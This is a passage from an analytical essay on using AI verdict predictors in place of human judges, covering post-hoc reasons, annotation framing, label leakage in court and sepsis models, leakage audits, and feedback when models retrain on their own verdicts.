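Volokh accepts that an AI judge's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. He asks only that the reasons support the verdict, and says people are in much the same position, since they often can't tell why they believed a witness. There is some evidence for this. Balagopalan et al. describe experiments by Keith Holyoak and colleagues in which people's view of ambiguous facts shifted to fit the verdict they were moving towards. They also note that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes up the reasons, and that many administrative decisions come without reasons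 unless somebody challenges them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that reasons supplied afterwards are not enough. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts human judges' decisions word for word from patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain patterns of characters occur in other documents. That is not the kind of reason that could justify taking his money. A human judge's reason may be bad, but it is at least an attempt at justification. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because nobody expects a forecast to have a moral or legal basis.

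Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that in many cases several outcomes are defensible, and one of them is right partly because a court reached it by weighing reasons. If so, a model that always gave the same verdicts as a good judge would still lack part of what makes the judge's verdicts right.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument works well against a verdict predictor with a justification added later, but it is less convincing against a model that works through the arguments before it reaches a verdict. Critics say that human brains also run on processes with no reasons in them, and he replies that human reasoning takes place at a higher level, in conscious thought. But he assumes that an AI system's decisions will rest on correlations no matter how the technology improves. If a model writes out an argument, and a different argument would have led it to a different verdict, then its verdict may be the product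 of correlations only in the sense that a judge's verdict is the product of neurons.

Hart suggests a more practical way to tell whether somebody is following a rule. A chess player can make a legal move without thinking about the rules, and a judge can decide on a hunch. We can tell they were following a rule if they justify what they did by it when challenged, keep to it on other occasions and criticise people who break it.

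Developers can partly check whether a model's stated reasons decide its verdicts. They can change a fact that the model's opinion relies on and see whether the verdict changes, then change the applicant's surname and see whether the verdict stays the same. One case proves little, because a verdict may rest on two grounds, either of which would be enough alone. But if, over hundreds of cases, changing the cited facts rarely changes the verdict and changing the surname often does, the stated reasons do not decide the verdicts. This test is easier to run on a model than on a human judge, who would remember the first version of the case.

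### Labels from people who were not judging

Even a developer who only wants to predict verdicts can collect the wrong labels. In content moderation, for example, annotators might mark whether a post contains threats or obscene language, and software might then apply a rule banning such posts. Balagopalan et al. tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether a post breaks the rule.

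The researchers invented four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features. A dog was unsuitable, for instance, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label every item in each version of the task. One group marked which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers then applied the code to their answers. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

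The people who only described features produced a higher share of violations than the other group under all four codes, whereas the shares should have been about the same if the two tasks were equivalent. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed statistically significantly for 37.8% of the meals, compared with 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which the describers often disagreed with each other, they differed significantly for 63%.

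A gap of this size can reverse a majority verdict. Suppose 11 out of 20 people describe a dog as large, but only 8 out of 20 say it breaks a rule against large dogs. A model trained on the majority's descriptions learns to treat the dog as breaking the rule, although most of the people asked to judge said it didn't.

The researchers tested whether the judging group had simply understood the setting better. They told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, but its answers still differed significantly from the judging group's. Whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features also made no significant difference. Balagopalan et al. suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate.

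The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the judging group's verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and found too many violations. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50–95% of it.

These figures are not estimates of typical error rates in real moderation systems, because the researchers picked items that arguably had at least one banned feature and paid online workers to apply invented rules with nothing at stake. The experiment also doesn't establish which group was right. Read literally, each code made any banned feature a violation, so one could argue that the describers followed it more faithfully.

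The order of questions may matter more in a real trial. Balagopalan et al. cite an older study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, who found that jurors were less likely to convict if they first had to estimate how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act.

Developers might also ask annotators whether a moderator would remove a post. With this wording, which Balagopalan et al. did not test, they would be asking for a prediction of someone else's verdict, as Holmes's client does. An annotator who thinks the moderators are too strict could honestly say both that a moderator would remove the post and that the post doesn't break the rule.

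## How does label leakage make a verdict predictor look better than it is?

Even when training labels come from people who were really judging, the inputs can reveal the verdict, a problem called label leakage. Case files often contain traces of the verdict, such as a phrase the judge wrote after making up her mind. A model that learns to use these traces will match the human verdicts well in testing, then do worse on cases that no human has judged first.

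A developer can find label leakage by asking whether each input would have existed in the same form before anyone had judged the case. The form matters because a description can be written long after the event. A worker may have lost her job in March, but if a judge wrote in November that she "failed to show" the dismissal was unfair, that wording gives away the result.

A verdict predictor's inputs can include smaller judgments that people made before the final one. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Karl Branting and others, who tried to predict whether an American bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer or close it. Models that read only the complaint scored at most 52 out of 100 on a standard measure. With the allegation codes that intake staff had assigned, the score rose to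 70. The codes are a fair input if the association automates only the later decision, but nobody will assign them if it also replaces the intake staff.

### The court that decides also writes the facts

Researchers can rarely get the documents that parties send to a court, but many courts publish their judgments. A judgment usually has a section on the facts, which researchers can give to a model as input, using the ruling as the label. However, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the court's "formulation cannot exist until the judgment is made." Before then, each side gives its own account and changes it in reply to the other's, and witnesses may say something different at the hearing. The court then decides which account to believe and leaves out whatever it considers legally irrelevant.

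*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016), the study that Pasquale and Cashwell criticised, used 584 judgments, half of which had found a violation. Aletras and colleagues wanted to predict outcomes from applications and briefs but had no access to these, so the judgments served as a "crude" proxy. They removed the section that announces the result, but acknowledged that the court's account of the facts might still be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome".

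They gave three reasons for thinking the risk was limited. The court mostly takes its facts from national courts that have already heard the complaint. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out crucial events. And the parties seldom dispute the facts as the court states them, only whether they amount to a violation.

These are good reasons to think the facts are true, but true facts can still leak the verdict. A court that finds a prison cell unlawfully cramped will probably give its measurements, while a court that rejects the complaint on other grounds may leave them out. A model could then learn to associate measurements with violations, even though both judgments are accurate and neither party objects to them. The defence is also weaker for courts that hear a case first, because they usually have to settle disputed facts themselves.

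### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference using documents that the Strasbourg court publishes, usually years before it rules. When the court takes an application further, it often sends the government concerned one of these documents, which summarises the applicant's account and asks the government to answer questions. The researchers matched the documents to the eventual decisions and trained each type of model twice on the same cases, once on the early documents and once on the facts in the final judgments. The models had to classify each case by whether the court found any violation.

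The results are in macro-F1, the measure Zambrano used for the custody models. Macro-F1 is the average of 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) over the possible verdicts. For each verdict, precision (*P*) is the share of the model's predictions of that verdict that were right, and recall (*R*) is the share of cases with that verdict that the model correctly predicted. Of the 540 test cases decided in 2019, 311 were violations. A model that always answered "violation" would be right 58% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 37 out of 100, because it would score zero on the other verdict.

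The table gives the scores of a simple model that weighs words and short phrases (an SVM) and of a neural language model (H-BERT). Each was trained on earlier cases and tested on those decided in the year shown.

| Year of decision | SVM, facts from the judgment | H-BERT, facts from the judgment | SVM, early document | H-BERT, early document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 | 82 | 64 | 66 |
| 2017 | 78 | 84 | 65 | 66 |
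| 2018 | 78 | 83 | 66 | 67 |
| 2019 | 79 | 92 | 65 | 64 |
| 2020 | 62 | 56 | 61 | 60 |

From 2016 to 2019, H-BERT scored 5 to 13 points higher than the SVM on the judgments' facts, but the two were never more than 2 points apart on the early documents. Anyone choosing a model by its score on finished judgments would have picked H-BERT and gained almost nothing on cases still to be decided. Both models are small by today's standards. A current one might predict much better from the early documents, but a high score on finished judgments wouldn't show that it could.

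Leakage explains only part of the gap. The early documents give just the applicant's side, while the judgments also draw on the government's reply. A model acting as the judge would see both sides, so its real performance might lie between the two sets of scores. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because cutting the judgments' facts to the length of the early documents left the SVM's scores about the same. In 2020 the gap disappeared because the scores on the judgments' facts fell sharply. The researchers looked for changes in the length, vocabulary, format and countries of the cases but could not explain the drop.

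Medvedeva and McBride later reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 used data suitable for predicting a future decision, and those reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Papers that took their inputs from finished judgments sometimes reported 98% or 99%. The papers cover different courts and tasks, so the Strasbourg experiment, which kept the cases the same, is better evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it uses early documents instead.

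Label leakage is hard to remove from a judgment, even by hand. In *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023) had law experts label every segment of 987 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, so that they could keep out what they call "spoilers". Given the facts and the court's reasons, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering "mother". When the researchers gave the models the decision itself and the lower court's judgment, accuracy reached 96%. People who read only the facts and reasons guessed 89–96% of a sample correctly, which Vaudaux and colleagues take as proof that the input contains enough information. But a court writes its reasons to justify its decision, so the reasons also fail the timing test, and the readers may have been inferring the verdict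 from the court's argument for it.

### Giveaway phrases in the UK Employment Tribunal

When no earlier documents are available, researchers can try to remove the leaks and see how the predictor's performance changes. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision can settle several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they split the decisions into 33,158 claims. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the rest had some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

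For each claim, the models received a description a few words long and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 words. Language models had written both from the tribunal's decision, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summaries. DeepSeek, a language model, labelled the 32,030 training claims from the decisions, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims.

Two law PhD students then read the same short texts as the models, predicted each outcome and noted whether the text revealed it. At least one of them found leakage in 289 test claims, or 25.6%, so telling a language model to leave out the outcome had not been enough to prevent leakage. Nearly all the standard models did better on these claims than on the others. The exception was a model that used only single words, perhaps because a verdict is revealed by a phrase like "was unfairly dismissed".

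The researchers looked more closely at a model that used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. They asked DeepSeek which of the phrases plausibly revealed a result, and it picked out 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They used this list in three experiments:

| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 leaking phrases | 56.07 |
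| All the phrases in training, but not the 200 in the test | 60.85 |
| Neither training nor testing on the 200 | 61.62 |

For comparison, a model that always answered "loss" would score about 22, and the PhD students scored about 51.

In the second row, a model given only 4% of the phrases beat the legal experts, so beating experts on texts like these is poor evidence of legal skill. Watson and colleagues agree, but they put more weight on the last row, where removing the 200 phrases before training lowered performance by only 0.65 points. They conclude that models can still find a genuine legal signal in published decisions once someone has cleaned them.

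Both results are possible because the phrases reveal some of the same information. A model that loses "claimant failed to" can rely on other words that tend to appear in the same summaries. Those words may describe facts that anybody could have known before the hearing, or they may be leaks that DeepSeek missed. We can't tell which from the last row. Removing phrases also doesn't fix a leak in the choice of facts, like the prison cell's measurements.

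The list of leaks is also doubtful. A law professor and a PhD candidate separately checked 30 of the phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed on 73% of them, while DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. Only ten of the 30 came from the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had passed as clean, which is far too few to show how many leaks it missed. DeepSeek probably also flagged some phrases that aren't leaks. "Unauthorised deduction from" is on the list, but it may simply name the type of claim, which the tribunal knows as soon as the worker files it.

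Such harmless phrases may account for part of the 56.07. A model that got all 289 flagged claims right and answered "loss" to all the others would score about 51 if the flagged claims had the usual mix of outcomes. The model with only the 200 phrases scored higher, so either the phrases included some legitimate information or the students overlooked some leaks.

The losses from masking are also small enough to treat with caution. An accuracy of about 62% on 1,128 claims has a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Comparing models on the same claims is more precise, but a difference of 0.65 points is still weak evidence of any loss. The experiment shows that leaks were present and that a model could use them, but not how well the model would do with the forms that workers and employers file before a hearing, which the researchers could not get.

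### A doctor's suspicion in the patient's record

Leakage can occur without a written judgment. In a hospital, a doctor who suspects an illness orders tests and starts treatment, and each order goes into the patient's record. A model trained on these records can learn to predict the illness from orders that reflect the doctor's suspicion.

The best-studied example is a model from Epic Systems, whose medical records software many American hospitals use. Every 20 minutes, it scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) checked the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The study measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than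 a patient without it, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met those criteria. When the researchers counted only scores from before any of these orders, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

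Some of the fall occurs because the record contains less data early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell when they counted only predictions made before the first order, from 0.60 to 0.51. This was a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the drop in Epic's model may therefore come from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest is consistent with leakage.

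*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the same version in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence of benefits to patients. Patients could benefit even if the model relies on label leakage, because an alert may prompt a doctor who already suspects sepsis to act sooner, but this would not mean the model could replace the doctor.

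Developers can reduce this kind of leakage, so the sharp drop in the first Epic model's performance at Michigan was not inevitable. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

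A sepsis diagnosis, like an arrest, is partly a human decision. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody noticed would count as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Staff also saw the model's alerts, which may have influenced the orders later used as labels.

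### Why the loss appears only on deployment

A separate test set doesn't catch leakage, because its cases come from the same archive as the training cases and contain the same kinds of giveaways from human judges. Suppose 40% of the cases contain a giveaway, and the model is right about 95% of these and 60% of the others. It will score about 74% on any test set drawn from that archive. If the model then replaces the judges and the giveaways stop, its accuracy will fall to about 60%.

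The model may do even worse because it has learned to rely on something that is now missing. In the tribunal study, a model trained with the 200 phrases and tested without them scored 60.85, compared with 61.62 for one that never had them. The difference is small, but leaving out whole sections of a judge's text could have a larger effect. A model may also have learned to treat the absence of a clue as evidence. If nearly all the patients with sepsis in its training data had a blood culture on order, it may score a patient without one as low risk. If the model is then used to decide who gets a blood culture, no patient will have one on order yet, so it may score even patients with sepsis as low risk.

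Label leakage can go unnoticed for years when a model only advises doctors. As long as the doctors keep ordering tests, the model's inputs reflect what they suspect, and its measured accuracy stays high even if its predictions add nothing to what they already know. An administrator who sees the model and the doctors almost always agree may decide that the doctors are unnecessary. But that agreement depends on the doctors' test orders, so it would not last if the doctors were removed.

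Some tools already ask for kinds of input that nobody tested them on. Medvedeva and McBride describe ADELE, a research website where people could enter their own claims in Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes and get a prediction. Its developers had neither trained nor evaluated it on user-written claims. Medvedeva and McBride also discuss a system for fair-trial cases that asks the user questions, some of which only a judge can answer with authority, so the user has to supply part of the verdict before the system can predict the rest.

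### How to audit a verdict predictor for leakage

An audit has to examine the model as well as its inputs. Large language models learn from public text that may include the judgments in the test set, news reports about them and later cases that cite them. Even if the case file passes the timing test, the model may have learned the outcome during training, which wouldn't help it predict the outcome of a new dispute.

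*Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) gives an example from programming contests. The original GPT-4, whose training data ran to September 2021, solved most Codeforces problems from before that date but failed on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised solutions. Newer models are far better programmers, but comparing their results on problems from before and after their training cutoff still works as a check. Watson and colleagues warn that court prediction is especially exposed to this problem because so many decisions are public.

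An institution that is thinking of replacing a judge with a model could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the exact moment at which the model will give its verdict, and which staff will still be working on the case before then. Medvedeva and McBride's checklist for developers likewise starts with who will use the system and at what stage.

2. For every input, find out who creates it and when. Remove anything that depends on the judge or on staff whom the model will replace. Check the meaning of numbers as well as text: "value of the claim" could be the sum the claimant first asked for or the sum the court later settled on. If staff can edit a record, use the version saved before the judge opened the file.

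3. Build the test set only from inputs that pass. Training data can be less strict. Medvedeva and McBride allow developers to train on finished judgments, as long as they test on material from before the decision.

4. Train a second model on nothing but the suspicious inputs, such as test orders or phrases from the judge's text. If it does nearly as well as the full model, treat the full model's score as unproven. Then remove those inputs and retrain, but don't take a small loss as proof that the rest is clean.

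5. Ask at least two people who know the work to mark leaks separately, and report how often they agree. Give them plenty of material that the software passed as clean, since that is where missed leaks will be. Report the model's score on the unmarked cases by itself.

6. Score the model at the moment when somebody would act on it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the second Epic model had an AUROC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

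7. If the predictor is a language model, turn off its web access and compare its scores on cases decided before and after its training data ends. Later cases may simply be harder, so run a small model trained only on older case files on both groups too. If only the language model gets worse, it has probably memorised some of the earlier cases. Another check is to take a published case, change the names and reverse the fact that decided it. A model that still gives the published verdict is either remembering the case or ignoring the fact.

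8. Finally, run the model on pending cases. Save its input and its verdict before any judge starts work, keep the verdict hidden from the judges, and wait for theirs. Medvedeva and McBride consider this the most dependable test. It takes longer than using an archive, but it needn't be enormous: 400 cases are enough to measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 4.5 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence. The institution has to do it while it still employs the judges.

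## What can retraining learn once the model supplies its own labels?

A verdict predictor with no leakage problem can still go out of date. Examiners change their standards, legislators change the rules, and applicants start writing about different things. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on recent cases, but those cases come with human verdicts only while people are still judging. Once the model has replaced the human judges, the recorded verdict on every recent case is the model's own output, so retraining on those records trains the model to predict its own verdicts.

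Running the model on pending cases before deployment, with its verdicts hidden from the judges, won't reveal this problem, because none of the model's mistakes enter its training data during the trial. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that such silent trials cannot capture what happens when mistakes do enter later training data.

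### When every label is the model's own

Suppose a model *f* takes over all the essay marking at a school. For a year, the school stores each essay *x* with the model's mark, *f*(*x*). The developer then trains a new model *g* to minimize the average of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² over these records. The old model already has an average error of zero, the lowest possible, so retraining returns the old model, as long as the new one is of a type that can reproduce it. Holding back some of the year's essays as a test set doesn't help, because their marks come from the old model too.

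This result holds however good or bad the marks are. A model that deducts 15 points for a foreign surname has zero error on its own marks, and so does a model that gives every essay 50. The result also holds if students change how they write. If they discover that the model rewards long words and hand in nonsense full of them, the model will give the nonsense high marks and still have zero error.

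Performative feedback is the effect a deployed model has on the cases and labels developers later use to train or test it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own deployment would leave it unchanged. Any model that supplies all of its own labels is performatively stable and gets a perfect score when tested against them.

In practice, each retraining uses a limited number of cases, which introduces small random errors. These accumulate without human verdicts to correct them. If each retraining shifts the mark for a given kind of essay by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the total shift after 16 retrainings has a standard deviation of 2 points.

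The model may also become more certain. Suppose it calculates a 51% chance that an essay deserves to pass, but the school records only "pass". Retraining on that record pushes the 51% towards 100%. The verdict stays the same, but if the school sends uncertain cases to an examiner, it will send fewer essays after each retraining.

Adam and colleagues simulated a milder form of the problem, in which only some of the model's mistakes become labels. They imagine a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient is about to die. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct. Using about 31,000 hospital records, they retrained models year by year and changed the label to "died" whenever a model had wrongly predicted death. All other labels stayed correct.

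The models got worse at predicting the original labels, but a model in this position can appear stable or even improving when its developers test it against the altered labels. When the initial false-alarm rate was 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression, because it could fit the false labels more closely. On a separate set of credit-risk data, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tried for finding the false labels afterwards did better than chance. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to discard every case that the model had flagged. A school that has automated all its marking can't use that remedy, because it would have to discard every essay.

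### When people still judge a share of the cases

Suppose instead that examiners mark a randomly chosen share *q* of the essays each year and the model marks the rest. The developer pools both sets of marks and retrains the model to output the average mark for each kind of essay. Meanwhile, the examiners' standard is changing, and the mark they would give a certain kind of essay rises by *d* points a year. This hypothetical case is simple enough to solve exactly.

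Let *h*ₜ be the mark that the examiners would give in year *t*, and let *m*ₜ be the mark given by the model that the developer trains at the end of that year. During the year, the school is still using the previous model, *m*ₜ₋₁. The new model's mark is therefore

*m*ₜ = *q* *h*ₜ + (1 − *q*) *m*ₜ₋₁

The model's lag behind the examiners is *L*ₜ = *h*ₜ − *m*ₜ. Substituting the first equation gives *L*ₜ = (1 − *q*)(*h*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁). Since the examiners have moved by *d* since the last retraining, the second bracket equals last year's lag plus *d*:

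*L*ₜ = (1 − *q*)(*L*ₜ₋₁ + *d*)

The lag stops changing when *L*ₜ equals *L*ₜ₋₁, which happens at

*L* = (1 − *q*)*d*/*q*

Just after retraining, the model ends up 3*d* behind the examiners if they mark a quarter of the essays, and 99*d* behind if they mark 1%. By the time the school uses the new model the following year, the examiners have moved by another *d*, so the gap is *d*/*q*, which is 4*d* in the first case and 100*d* in the second.

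At 1%, the lag would take centuries to approach its final value, but the model would be of little use long before then. After ten years, the examiners have moved by 10*d* and the model by only about 0.5*d*, so the model is nearly as out of date as one that was never retrained.

The school may not notice the gap if it checks the model in use against all of the year's recorded marks. The difference is zero on the share 1 − *q* that the model marked and *d*/*q* on the share *q* that examiners marked, so the average is *q* × *d*/*q* = *d*, whatever *q* is. A school where examiners mark half the essays will eventually get the same reassuring figure as one where they mark 1%. To see the real gap of *d*/*q*, a school has to check the model against the examiners' marks alone.

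Even that check can fail if the examiners see the model's mark first and shift their own marks towards it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose they move a fraction *a* of the way from their own mark to the model's. An examiner's recorded mark is then *h*ₜ − *a*(*h*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁), and substituting this into the first equation gives the same equation with *q* replaced by *q*(1 − *a*). If examiners mark a quarter of the essays and move halfway, the model learns as slowly as if independent examiners had marked only an eighth, and the lag rises from 3*d* to 7*d*.

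In the following year the real gap is 8*d*, but the examiners report only half of it, 4*d*. Independent examiners would also report 4*d*, because in their case the real gap is 4*d*. The school therefore can't tell from the reported gap whether its examiners are anchored. The table gives the long-run figures for a standard that rises by one point a year.

| Share marked by examiners | Anchoring | Lag after retraining | Real gap the next year | Gap examiners report | Average difference over all records |
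|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | none | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | none | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | halfway | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | none | 99 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

If the examiners change their standard once and then keep it, the model catches up by closing a share *q* of the gap at each retraining, where *q* is the share of essays marked by independent examiners. After five years, less than a quarter of the gap is left if they mark a quarter of the essays, and about 95% is left if they mark 1%.

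The lag comes from pooling the two kinds of mark. If the school records who gave each mark and the developer trains only on the examiners' marks, the new model can match their current standard whatever *q* is, though it has fewer essays to learn from. Anchoring would still pull the examiners' marks towards the old model's.

Developers also have to choose how long to keep old data. Marks from before deployment reflect an old standard, so keeping them makes the model slower to adapt, but they are free of the model's mistakes. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, frequent retraining did significantly more damage when developers trained only on a sliding window of recent data than when they kept everything. A school should probably keep its old human marks if its standards hardly change, but it has more reason to drop them if it has just rewritten its marking scheme.

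### Errors that training adds each time

In the marking example, the gap grows because the examiners' judgments move away from the model's, but training can also widen it by biasing the model. If each retraining adds a bias *δ* to the bias already in the labels, and the biased model supplies a share 1 − *q* of the next labels, the same calculation gives a long-run bias of *δ*/*q*.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a bound of this form for models whose outputs end up in later training data. If people label *m* new examples in each round and the model labels *k*, the bias stays below *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*, provided each round of training adds at most *δ*. Since *m*/(*m* + *k*) is the human share *q*, this is *δ*/*q* again. When the human share is small, the bias can grow to many times *δ*, though it need not grow forever.

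Training can add bias even when the labels are accurate. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds are nurses, a model that always outputs the more likely label will call all of them nurses, just as a model trained to copy biased judges can reject a whole group. Once the model's labels are added to the training data, the next model learns from data in which a higher proportion of the women are labeled as nurses. A model that instead labeled a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" would leave the proportion unchanged.

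To test what happens when a model is retrained on its own labels, researchers trained one to label who is doing what in a photo. In the activities they studied, people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model labelled 90% as female. The researchers started with 20,000 photos labelled by people and added 5,000 in each round. After 16 rounds, the model's figure had risen to 97% when the model labelled four-fifths of the new photos. It had risen to 95% when the model labelled half, even though people had supplied 60,000 of the 100,000 labels in that run. Most of the distortion, the rise from 70% to 90%, came before any feedback. Feedback then reduced the share of subjects not labelled female from 10% to 3% in one run and 5% in the other.

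Feedback was much less harmful in an experiment on classifying animals and objects, where half of the images showed dogs. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved because the training set was growing, so a rise in overall accuracy doesn't show that the bias is under control. The first model had little bias to pass on, which probably explains most of the difference between the two experiments. An institution therefore needs to measure how much its first model's verdicts differ from human ones for each group before adding them to the training data.

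### Stable, optimal and right

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of models that change their own data. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the high rate makes a default more likely. The theory describes such effects with a distribution map, D(*θ*), which gives the distribution of cases and labels that would result from deploying a model with parameters *θ*.

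Ordinary retraining then becomes a procedure called repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys that one:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average loss on data from D(*θ*ₜ)

A performatively stable model is one that this step returns unchanged. Whether retraining ever reaches one depends on three quantities:

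- *ε* limits how strongly the data react to the model. A change of one unit in the parameters shifts the distribution by at most *ε*. The distance here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
- *β* limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.
- *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its minimum.

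Perdomo and colleagues prove that if *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most that ratio. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

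The marking example fits this theory if the examiners keep a fixed standard, since the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. With squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal and cancel out. Raising the model's mark by one point raises the average recorded mark by 1 − *q*, so *ε* is 1 − *q*, and so is the whole ratio. Any human share above zero satisfies the condition, and retraining converges on the examiners' standard, quickly at 25% and very slowly at 1%. With no human marks, the ratio is exactly 1, so the guarantee no longer holds and the model stays where it started.

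A stable model need not be the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own deployment. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance is 70% if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing "70%" raises it to 74%. The stable forecast is 75%, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 75%. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83%, even though the chance of heads is then only about 77%. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, and in this example that reduces the error by more than overstating the chance adds to it.

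Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a model can lower its loss. It can learn, by fitting the world as it is, or steer, by changing the world to make it easier to predict. A model that gives every verdict has complete power to steer. Its loss after deployment is zero whatever it outputs, so every such model is both stable and optimal, whether or not its verdicts are right.

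Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss satisfies certain conditions, which gives some support to the common practice of just retraining. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that a stable model can also be the worst possible. Simplified to a single number, their example has data *z* that always equal 0.75*θ* and a loss of *θ*²/2 − *θz*. Each retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75, so the model converges to 0. The loss after deployment is −*θ*²/4, which is highest at 0. Every retraining therefore improves the fit to the data the developer has just collected but increases the loss once the new model is in use. The example is artificial, but it satisfies the condition for convergence, so convergence alone doesn't show that a model is good.

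Economists argued about forecasts that affect their own outcomes long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast published with authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a correct public forecast can still exist. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast between the lowest and highest possible values must come true. When a model gives the verdicts, its forecast is itself the outcome, so every forecast comes true.

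Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to make accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. An institution that wants good verdicts therefore needs more than accurate predictions.

### When people judge only certain kinds of case

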